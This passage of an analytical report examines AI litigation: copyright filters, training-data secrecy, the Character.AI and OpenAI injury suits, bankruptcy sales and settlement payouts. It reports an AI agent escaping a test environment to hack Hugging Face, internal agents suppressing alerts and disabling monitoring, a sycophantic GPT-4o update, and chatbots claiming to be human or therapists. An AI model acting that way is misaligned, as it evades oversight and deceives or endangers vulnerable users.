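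Authors probably lose few sales to people extracting books from chatbots, since anyone willing to do that could more easily find a pirated copy. Extraction matters more in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. If they are right, refusals and filters could help a developer defend the model itself as well as its replies.

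### Do these safeguards reduce other harms?

Filters that compare output with reference files can't screen for dangerous advice, because no such file exists for it. A reply that harms a suicidal teenager may consist of ordinary, sympathetic sentences, and whether it is dangerous depends on who is reading and what they said earlier. Manipulation can also build up over months without any single message that a filter could flag.

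Software can only estimate risks such as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a system that grades these four on a four-step scale using classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. Separate matching tools look for known text and code.

A classifier that estimates whether a user is in danger will raise many false alarms when such danger is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in serious danger, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it will find 90 of the 100 users in danger and flag almost 10,000 other people. That many false alarms is acceptable if the product responds by showing a helpline number, but not if it ends the conversation or calls the police. A filter that checks text against song lyrics raises far fewer, because a long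 passage rarely matches a song by accident.

Real filters can make far more mistakes than this. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested AI models on 600 puzzles hidden in stories, and a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on each of the 14 it got to answer, so the filter had stopped it from doing something it was good at.

Even so, work on copyright safeguards could make other safeguards cheaper, because both need software that intercepts replies before users see them, staff who try to break the product, and a way to handle complaints. The best evidence is Microsoft's indemnity, which covers customers' text products against copyright claims only if they also switch on the jailbreak filter. That filter can stop people from extracting dangerous instructions as well as lyrics.

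However, Microsoft seems mostly to have reused safety filters for copyright, not the reverse. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) describes the copyright and jailbreak tools as additions to existing content filters. The tests that Microsoft's indemnity requires check only for copied material. The indemnity covers intellectual property claims but not injuries, so it gives customers no comparable reward for keeping the self-harm filter at its strictest setting.

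Claimants cite a company's existing filters as evidence that it could have built others. The Raines allege that OpenAI could stop conversations about copyrighted material and should have stopped their son's. When Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, they argued that it already blocked violence and nudity and could have blocked their characters too. A copyright filter may therefore make it harder for a developer to argue in court that it could not monitor conversations. But recognising a cartoon character is much easier than recognising despair, so the comparison is not enough to prove the Raines' allegation.

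### Have the lawsuits made developers more secretive?

Anthropic's research helped authors sue it. *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the complaint quoted a December 2021 paper. In it, Anthropic described a dataset that drew mostly on the Pile, a public collection released by EleutherAI, and included "32% internet books". The Pile contained a set of pirated books, and it went offline under pressure from rights holders, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

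Other developers could learn from Meta's experience to disclose less about their training data. Meta listed the sources of its first Llama model in February 2023, and authors cited that list when they sued on 7 July. Llama 2 came out 11 days later, and Meta described its data only as publicly available. Meta must have written most of that description before the suit, but other developers had already faced claims by then, which may have influenced it.

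EleutherAI says that researchers at some companies have blamed lawsuits for their inability to publish work on training data. It also argues that the suits greatly reduced disclosure without meaningfully changing where developers got their data. The claim about data sources is now too strong, because it came before the authors' settlement and Suno's retraining. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously calls lawsuits "one of several factors". EleutherAI co-organised the meeting behind that paper and campaigns for open data, so the two sources are not independent.

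Competition is the main alternative explanation. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, it cited competition and safety. A company might prefer not to mention lawsuits, but it would also have good reason to keep the details of a successful model from its rivals.

Litigation has probably added to the secrecy that competition already encouraged among AI developers, but nobody has measured how much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness more broadly, scoring developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Scores rose in 2024 while lawsuits were multiplying, but largely because companies could submit new information directly to the researchers. The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret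 because the index used different criteria and added companies. Most of the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and Amazon down 2. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

Secrecy about training data makes copyright claims harder to bring. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a UK survey in which 22% of artists said that developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure. Filters make claims harder still by hiding evidence. In the Munich case over song lyrics, the evidence of memorisation came from prompting OpenAI's public product. A filter that blocked the lyrics would have hidden that evidence without removing them from the model. File-sharing companies had responded to liability in a similar way, by redesigning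 their programs so that the companies could not see what users shared.

Even a claimant who reaches court may struggle to find out what a model contains. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how OpenAI, instead of searching its own data for the newspapers suing it, let them inspect the data on tightly controlled computers. In November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could not reliably use it to show where their articles appeared.

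Secrecy about training data also harms people who will never sue. EleutherAI points out that some developers warn their models could help people write malware or design weapons, but don't disclose how they remove dangerous material from the training data. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the removal works.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing this on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed the published summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the official template calls for them. It also found that none mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits.

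By December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries of AI training data and judged that another 46 models should have one. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ each for usefulness. The best grades went to small developers such as Pleias, which trains on openly licensed text and so risks much less by describing it.

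## Have injury lawsuits made AI products safer?

Two chatbot makers changed their products after families sued them, but nobody has shown that the changes prevent harm. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots a year after the first family sued it. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Neither company could buy permission to carry on as before. But regulators, journalists and members of Congress were pressing both companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

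### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed conversational AI at Google, then left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or characters users have invented. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehired both founders.

That October Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling in the case, describes her allegations, which the judge had to assume were true for that ruling. According to Garcia, Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters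 from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He exchanged affectionate messages with one of the chatbots moments before he died.

A therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. A jury would have had to decide how much the chatbots contributed, and the company could have pointed to the diagnosis.

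Garcia concentrated on the app's design. She alleged that Character.AI did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. She also objected that the chatbots stuttered, displayed "typing" dots and often insisted they were real people, and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

### The ruling of May 2025

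The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. They did not rely mainly on Section 230, perhaps because a chatbot writes its own replies. On 20 May 2025 Conway let nearly all the claims proceed.

Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. But a Florida trial court had accepted that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. Conway ruled similarly that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not as far as they arose from the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

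The defendants compared the chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they are, which left the question open.

The company also argued that it owed Sewell no legal duty. Florida law usually holds people responsible for preventing someone's suicide only if they have that person in their custody. But it imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control the risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test.

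Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway still allowed claims that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly assisted its maker. Garcia had alleged that Google's researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. This part of the ruling may have mattered most for compensation, because Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal had left behind "a shell of a company", while Google could pay any plausible award.

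A trial judge's ruling before anyone has produced evidence doesn't bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that this one would encourage more suits but warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. More suits followed. The ruling raised the chance that victims recover their losses (q in the earlier injury example), because the company could no longer count on an early dismissal.

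### The age limit

Character.AI made smaller changes first. In October 2024, as Garcia's suit became public, it announced clearer reminders that its characters are not real people and a notice after an hour of use. In December two Texas families sued, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Within days the company announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers.

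Disney added to the pressure in September 2025 by demanding the removal of chatbots based on its characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026) quotes Disney's complaint that some of these chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. After the chatbots were removed, a child could still have the same kind of conversation with a character to which Disney had no rights.

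In the same month, the FTC began asking seven companies how their chatbots affect children. In Senate testimony on 16 September, Garcia (2025) criticised chatbot designs with a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company first limited these chats to two hours a day and introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

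Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said it was the "only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Bergman was still suing the company, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it, but he had an interest in showing that lawsuits work.

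Garcia called the age check "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, welcomed the change as a good first step but said it did not change the incentives to design manipulative products, to which adults are also susceptible. She also worried about cutting off children who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January 2026 that children could easily get round the limit by entering a false birthdate. The state also objected to the new Stories feature, in which under-18s could still set up romantic or violent scenes between characters.

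No published study shows whether the limit protects anyone. In November 2026, a year after it took effect, about 2.1 million of the company's 21 million US accounts belonged to people registered as minors. Those accounts may be dormant or may use only the remaining features, so the number doesn't show that the limit failed. A child who gave a false birthdate would count as an adult in these figures.

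Teenagers who lose access may also move to a rival. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Court filings on 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case. They had also settled four others, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to KEYT, a California television station. Bergman represented all five families. The defendants did not admit liability, and the terms are confidential.

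The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The final settlement and dismissal came well after that deadline, in October 2026, according to Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026).

Kentucky sued the company on 8 January, the day after its settlement with five families became public. The company was still exposed to claims from states and from any family that had not yet sued.

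Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal and operational problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions significant revenue problems as well as the lawsuits over children's deaths. Because the settlement is confidential, it is impossible to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. The company had also lost its founders and then its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, whom Disney hired in September 2026.

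### Selling the company and its users' conversations

The company chose Chapter 11, the form of US bankruptcy in which a business can keep operating while a court supervises its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer on those terms generally doesn't inherit the seller's old lawsuits, and people with claims have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

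Disney made the opening offer, seeking a licence to Character.AI's technology a year after sending the company a legal demand, according to The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*. This reverses the usual licensing deal, in which the AI company pays the copyright owner.

Character.AI gave the results of the auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

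| Buyer | Price | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC | More than $32 million in cash and other consideration | The app, the brand, the AI models and adult users' accounts |
| Disney | $20 million | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and certain legal claims that belong to Character.AI |

The winning bid for the app included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the two bids total about $52 million, roughly 2% of the value of Google's 2024 deal.

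The main dispute was over users' conversations. Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) announced the states' first notice to the court, two days after the bankruptcy filing. Children had confided in chatbots that posed as friends, therapists and doctors. The states argued that the company had promised not to sell their personal information.

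The states set nine conditions for any sale of Character.ai's user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract that the company offered to bidders. Under Smirks and Pangs's opening bid, the chats would move without users' further consent and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The data include IP addresses and risk scores the company gave to users it flagged.

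Character.AI now says no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer, which partly answers the objection. It also says it is transferring adults' conversations only so that those users can keep using the service. But the exclusion can't cover children who registered as adults unless the company has identified them. Jones points out that deleting children's chats would not remove what the models had already learned from them, and the models are part of the sale.

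On 20 November the states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited FTC cases, including one in which the agency made the owner of Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app, destroy the data it had collected from children and the models built with that data.

Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the two sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether the states will get these protections.

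### The suits against OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and many other families have followed. The group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California before adding four more on 14 October 2026. The state's courts are handling many of these cases together.

The claims now cover much more than teenage suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to other users' mental health. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. A safeguard that recognises suicidal users would not have prevented this alleged harm.

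OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for Adam Raine's death. Causation may be easier to prove in the epilepsy case, where the parents can point to specific advice.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and to OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI made some models flattering and emotional to keep people using them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

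A deception claim puts less direct pressure on a developer to change its product than an injury claim does. OpenAI could answer part of the states' case by describing ChatGPT more cautiously or raising its age rating. That would help parents who read the warning, but it would not change ChatGPT's conversations. The states' claims about data and manipulative design would be harder to answer this way.

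### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made the first of these changes before any family had sued it over a death.

- In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything.
- On 29 September 2025 it released parental controls. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress.
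- In October 2025 it reported that it had retrained ChatGPT's main model, with advice from mental health professionals, to respond better to users in crisis.
- In January 2026 it began estimating which users were under 18 from how they used ChatGPT, so that it could apply teenage settings to people who had not given their real age.

The best evidence that AI products have become safer comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 it tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version met OpenAI's standard in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

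That is a substantial improvement, but OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. They also measure what the model wrote, not whether anyone sought help or survived.

Even a low failure rate matters when so many people are affected. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. If the model failed 1% of them, 12,000 people a week would get a poor reply.

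Parental controls help only if a parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it. Garcia and the Raines both say they did not know what their sons were discussing with a chatbot.

Counting lawsuits would not show whether the changes had worked either. Families often sue a year or more after a death, so a new complaint may concern an older version of the product. Publicity also leads families to connect an earlier death with a chatbot.

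### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

| Change | Lawsuits just before | Other pressure just before |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's reminders, October 2024 | Garcia's, at the same time | Press reports of Sewell's death |
| Character.AI's model for teenagers, December 2024 | The Texas families', days earlier | Reports of chatbots imitating dead teenagers |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None over a death | Complaints from users |
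| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines', a month earlier | The FTC's inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI's age limit, November 2025 | Judge Conway's ruling in May; new suits in September | The FTC's inquiry, press investigations, a Senate bill and a new California law on companion chatbots |
| OpenAI's age estimates, January 2026 | Several more families', in November | California's law taking effect |

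The timing suggests that lawsuits mattered, especially at OpenAI. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. It could hardly have designed them from nothing in that time, so the suit probably sped up work already under way. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also said that recent tragedies had led it to publish more about users in distress sooner than planned. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which was close to what the Raines alleged.

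Character.AI attributed its age limit partly to questions from regulators, but it had a reason not to credit the lawsuits while it was defending itself against them. Federal rules of evidence reduced the legal risk of changing the product, because they generally stop claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective.

A press investigation also led Character.AI to remove some chatbots without a court's involvement. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who claimed to be a child. The company removed that chatbot and several others but left the service open to teenagers.

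In 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the FTC included Meta in its inquiry into companion chatbots. Meta then announced tools that would let parents block its AI characters. So bad publicity and regulators can prompt some change without a suit over a chatbot death. Character.AI, which did face such suits, went further and ended children's chats altogether. The comparison is rough because Meta was already facing the states' lawsuits over its social media apps, and companion chatbots were a small part of its business.

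Considering each cause separately also understates the lawsuits' indirect effect. Garcia testified before the Senate because of her son's death, which her suit had made nationally known. Kathleen Farley, of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, expected other companies to adopt age checks in response to government probes and to the public outcry the litigation had caused.

Character.AI's age limit fits poorly with the prediction that developers with few assets will carry on much as before until they close. The company had far less money than OpenAI but made a more drastic change. One explanation is that excluding minors cost it little. For example, a hypothetical chatbot company has $30 million in annual revenue, a tenth of it from minors. Each year it expects one claim from a minor's family, with an even chance of a $10 million award. Excluding minors costs it $3 million in revenue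 and saves it $5 million in expected damages. Excluding adults as well would cost another $27 million, which only far more claims could justify.

The same figures show why the company may not try hard to catch children who lie about their age. If half the minors get past the check, the company keeps $1.5 million of the revenue from minors. It may also have a better defence if their families sue, since it can argue that the child deceived it.

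Pressure from Google may also explain the age limit. Google was a defendant in the same cases and had a great deal to lose, though there is no public evidence that it asked for the limit. Character.AI may also have hoped to attract investors or a buyer, who would have been wary of a service that was still adding to its legal risks. If so, liability still influenced the company, even though it couldn't pay large damages itself.

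### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's suit against OpenAI concerns a company's computers, not an injured user. In July 2026, an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

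California started investigating after the break-in, which it calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its central allegation is that a lack of safeguards led to the attack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from risky practices. This avoids two weaknesses of the families' suits. The state doesn't have to wait for a person to be hurt, and the payment would depend on what OpenAI gained, regardless of how much damage Hugging Face suffered.

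OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, published technical and independent reports, and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It began this work before California sued, so the suit can't have prompted it, although the investigation may have added pressure. The break-in alone gave OpenAI strong reasons to act, because business customers need to trust its agents. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

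It is uncertain whether the new safeguards work. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this as evidence of danger, but it may also show that OpenAI had become better at finding such behaviour.

The state has in effect used OpenAI's openness against it. This could make developers more secretive about dangerous failures, as the copyright suits may have made them about training data. California's order could counter this by requiring OpenAI to keep reporting, which is one advantage it has over a private payment.

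### What a settlement leaves undecided

No court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a user's death, based on coverage up to early December 2026. Garcia's case came closest to testing the question in public, but it settled before a jury heard it. The settlement left open whether chatbot output is speech, whether the app was defective, whether it contributed to Sewell's death and whether Google shared the responsibility. The next family can cite Conway's ruling but still has to argue each point from the beginning.

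Secrecy also makes it harder to value later claims. Anthropic's settlement with authors paid about $3,100 a book, a public figure that other authors can use in negotiations. Families suing OpenAI have no comparable figure from the Character.AI cases. The defendants and Bergman know what the five families accepted, but a family with a different lawyer does not.

The public also doesn't know whether the families obtained any promises about the product. If they did, outsiders can't check whether the company has kept them. By contrast, Meta's settlement with the states listed its product changes and provided for an auditor.

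Character.AI presented the age limit as voluntary, and the buyer has promised only in general terms to maintain the company's safety standards. The new owner could let teenagers back in unless the judge writes the limit into the sale order or a law requires it.

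## Who bears the harms that licences and settlements leave over?

A licence or settlement pays the people whose claims the defendant wanted to end, and the negotiators have little reason to bargain for anyone else. The people who bear the remaining harm include session musicians whose labels signed the deals, authors who never registered their books, women and girls whose faces appear in fake sexual pictures, and families who will sue a chatbot maker in the future.

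### How the labels shared an earlier windfall

Record labels control the recordings they license, so the money reaches them first and they decide, within their contracts, how much to pass on. The closest precedent is Spotify, which gave the major labels shares as part of their first licensing deals. According to Complete Music Update, artists wanted part of the profit from those shares because their recordings had given the labels the power to demand them.

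The figures below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026), except Sony's payment, which comes from Celebrity Net Worth, a weaker source.

| Label | Proceeds of the sale | Artists' share | Did the label subtract what artists owed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, 2018 | $504 million | $126 million (25%) | Yes |
| Sony, 2018 | $768 million | $250 million (about 33%) | No |
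| Universal, first half of 2026 | $467 million | Not announced; estimated at $131 million (28%) | It has promised not to |

The last column matters as much as the percentages because a label usually keeps an artist's royalties until it has recovered the advance it paid. If an artist still owed $50,000 and was due $10,000 of the Spotify money, Sony would have paid the artist $10,000, while Warner would have reduced the debt to $40,000 and paid no cash. Universal's promise dates from 2018, when Taylor Swift made it a condition of signing with the label, so her bargaining power helped artists who had none.

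The labels haven't published how they are dividing the money from Suno and Udio. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal lets its artists choose whether to take part in AI training, and Universal says its AI licences ensure that artists are paid. Session musicians, who play on other people's records and usually earn a fee for each session, say they have received nothing.

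### The musicians' union suit

The musicians' union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Warner and Universal in New York in June 2026. The suit relies on a "new use" clause in the union's contract with the labels. If a label uses a recording made since 1954 for a purpose the contract doesn't cover, it must tell the union and pay the musicians who played on it. They are owed what they would have earned under the union agreement that covers the new purpose, since the clause sets no rate of its own.

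No union agreement covers AI training, so Universal argues that it owes nothing. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* (2026), the union replies that the clause is open to more than one reading, that the contract's rates for sampling could serve as a guide, and that the duty to notify applies whatever the rate. Warner calls the suit an attempt to gain an advantage in talks over the next contract. Its lawyer told the court that the two sides had resolved similar gaps over video games and foreign licences by bargaining.

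That history helps the labels, because it suggests that the clause alone didn't set a price. But on their reading, the clause requires no payment for uses that nobody foresaw, which is an odd result for a clause about new uses. At a hearing in July, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the people who made the music. In mid-September he was still considering the labels' motions to dismiss the case.

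The American Federation of Musicians can't say how much its members are owed. Its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that the labels have refused to identify the recordings they licensed, the artists on them or the dates. The union believes thousands of recordings are involved. Houghton (2026) points out in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that the labels may have to disclose the contracts if the case survives.

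With a win, musicians would be paid for records they have already made. A guitarist who loses future session work to generated songs would get little, because the clause covers the use of old recordings and not the loss of new work.

### Dividing Anthropic's $1.5 billion

Authors did better because a court publicly supervised how the settlement was divided. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved it on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026)). The lawyers received $100 million. The judge cut the payment to each of the three authors who brought the case from the requested $50,000 to $15,000 (Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026)).

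Owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 titles, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 a title, about 70% of the total, so the full payment is roughly $3,150. The rest will follow Anthropic's final payment, due 30 days after the company's stock market listing.

An author whose publisher still holds the rights normally splits the money equally with the publisher, so each gets about $1,570. Educational books follow different rules. Some publishers claimed the whole sum, which the Authors Guild says was a mistake, and the administrator has been correcting those claims. Owners of the remaining 42,000 or so titles get nothing, and they can no longer sue over those downloads unless they opted out.

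### The books that did not count

The settlement covers only about 7% as many works as the number of files Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. The gap overstates how many authors lost out, because the files included duplicates and works that nobody could have claimed for. Still, the conditions excluded many real books. To qualify, a book needed a standard book number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to be made before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

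Authors hold copyright without registering their work, but US courts award statutory damages only for works registered in time. A writer's eligibility for the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement could therefore depend on whether the publisher had registered the book in time. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* gives the example of Macmillan, which hadn't registered some of its titles. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that foreign authors are less likely to have registered in the US. Currier (2026), in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*, quotes a report that one writer told the judge the settlement's list counted each registration number as one work even where it covered several books.

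Excluded authors keep the right to sue, but it is worth very little. Without statutory damages they must prove an actual loss, and the obvious one is the $20 price of a single copy, which is too little to justify a federal lawsuit.

### Unsigned musicians and the shared pool

NPR reports that Suno has told a court its training data included nearly every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. Those files presumably included recordings by musicians without a label. These musicians have no company to license their work in bulk, and Universal's deal with Udio doesn't pay them.

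They may also lose streaming income as AI songs take a share of the royalty pool. Suppose a musician earns $10,000 a year from a service with no AI songs. If AI songs come to account for 3% of plays and the pool doesn't grow, the musician gets

10,000 × 97/100 = $9,700.

The French service Deezer reports figures close to this. In Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), fully AI-generated songs made up more than half of new uploads at their peak in June, but only 1–3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that bots rather than listeners were responsible. Deezer removes fraudulent plays before dividing the money. If AI songs have 3 plays in every 100 and 85% of those drop out, 0.45 remain, and the musician gets

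10,000 × 97/97.45 ≈ $9,954.

The loss falls from $300 to about $46. Deezer also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, so a service that takes fewer precautions probably has a higher share of AI plays and pays human musicians less.

Universal's digital chief, Michael Nash, has cited the company's 2025 market share, its highest since 2013, as "empirical disproof" of the claim that AI songs were hurting it (Ingham (2026), in *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the ‘leakage’ causing analyst discomfort*). Two years earlier, Universal had warned a court that AI songs would dilute the royalty pool. Both could be true, since the warning was about the future. But a large company's market share doesn't show how AI songs affect musicians outside the company.

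The size of the loss also depends on how a service divides its revenue. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) compares the shared pool with a user-centric rule, under which each subscriber's fee goes only to the musicians that subscriber plays. Someone who never played an AI song would then send no money to its maker. The paper still defends the shared pool, finding that it can resist fraud unless the fraudsters' technology is very good. Precautions can also cost small musicians money. Since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays over the previous year.

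### Voices and faces

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. Two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings for $1,200 and $400 to clients who, they say, promised to use them only for research or internal tests. They later found that Lovo, an AI company, was selling copies of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected most of their copyright and trademark claims but let their claims under state laws that protect a person's identity continue.

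A performer can also sell permission to clone their voice. In 2023 the singer Grimes invited anyone to use an AI version of her voice in return for half the revenue. Techdirt's *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool To ‘Solve’ The Problems* presents this arrangement as better than going to court. Such a deal works because the buyer is willing to negotiate, the singer accepts the use, and there is revenue to share. It does not help someone who gets a phone call asking for money in a relative's cloned voice.

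Sexual images made without consent meet none of those conditions. Adults can agree to appear in sexual pictures, and some do so for a living, so sexual content alone doesn't rule out a licence. The injury is that the person did not agree, and money paid afterwards compensates for the wrong without turning it into a sale. The person making the picture often wants to humiliate someone and has no interest in a contract. As with other injuries, the developer doesn't know who the next victim will be. The law forbids any sale of sexual images of children, which is the third kind of protection in Calabresi and Melamed's scheme.

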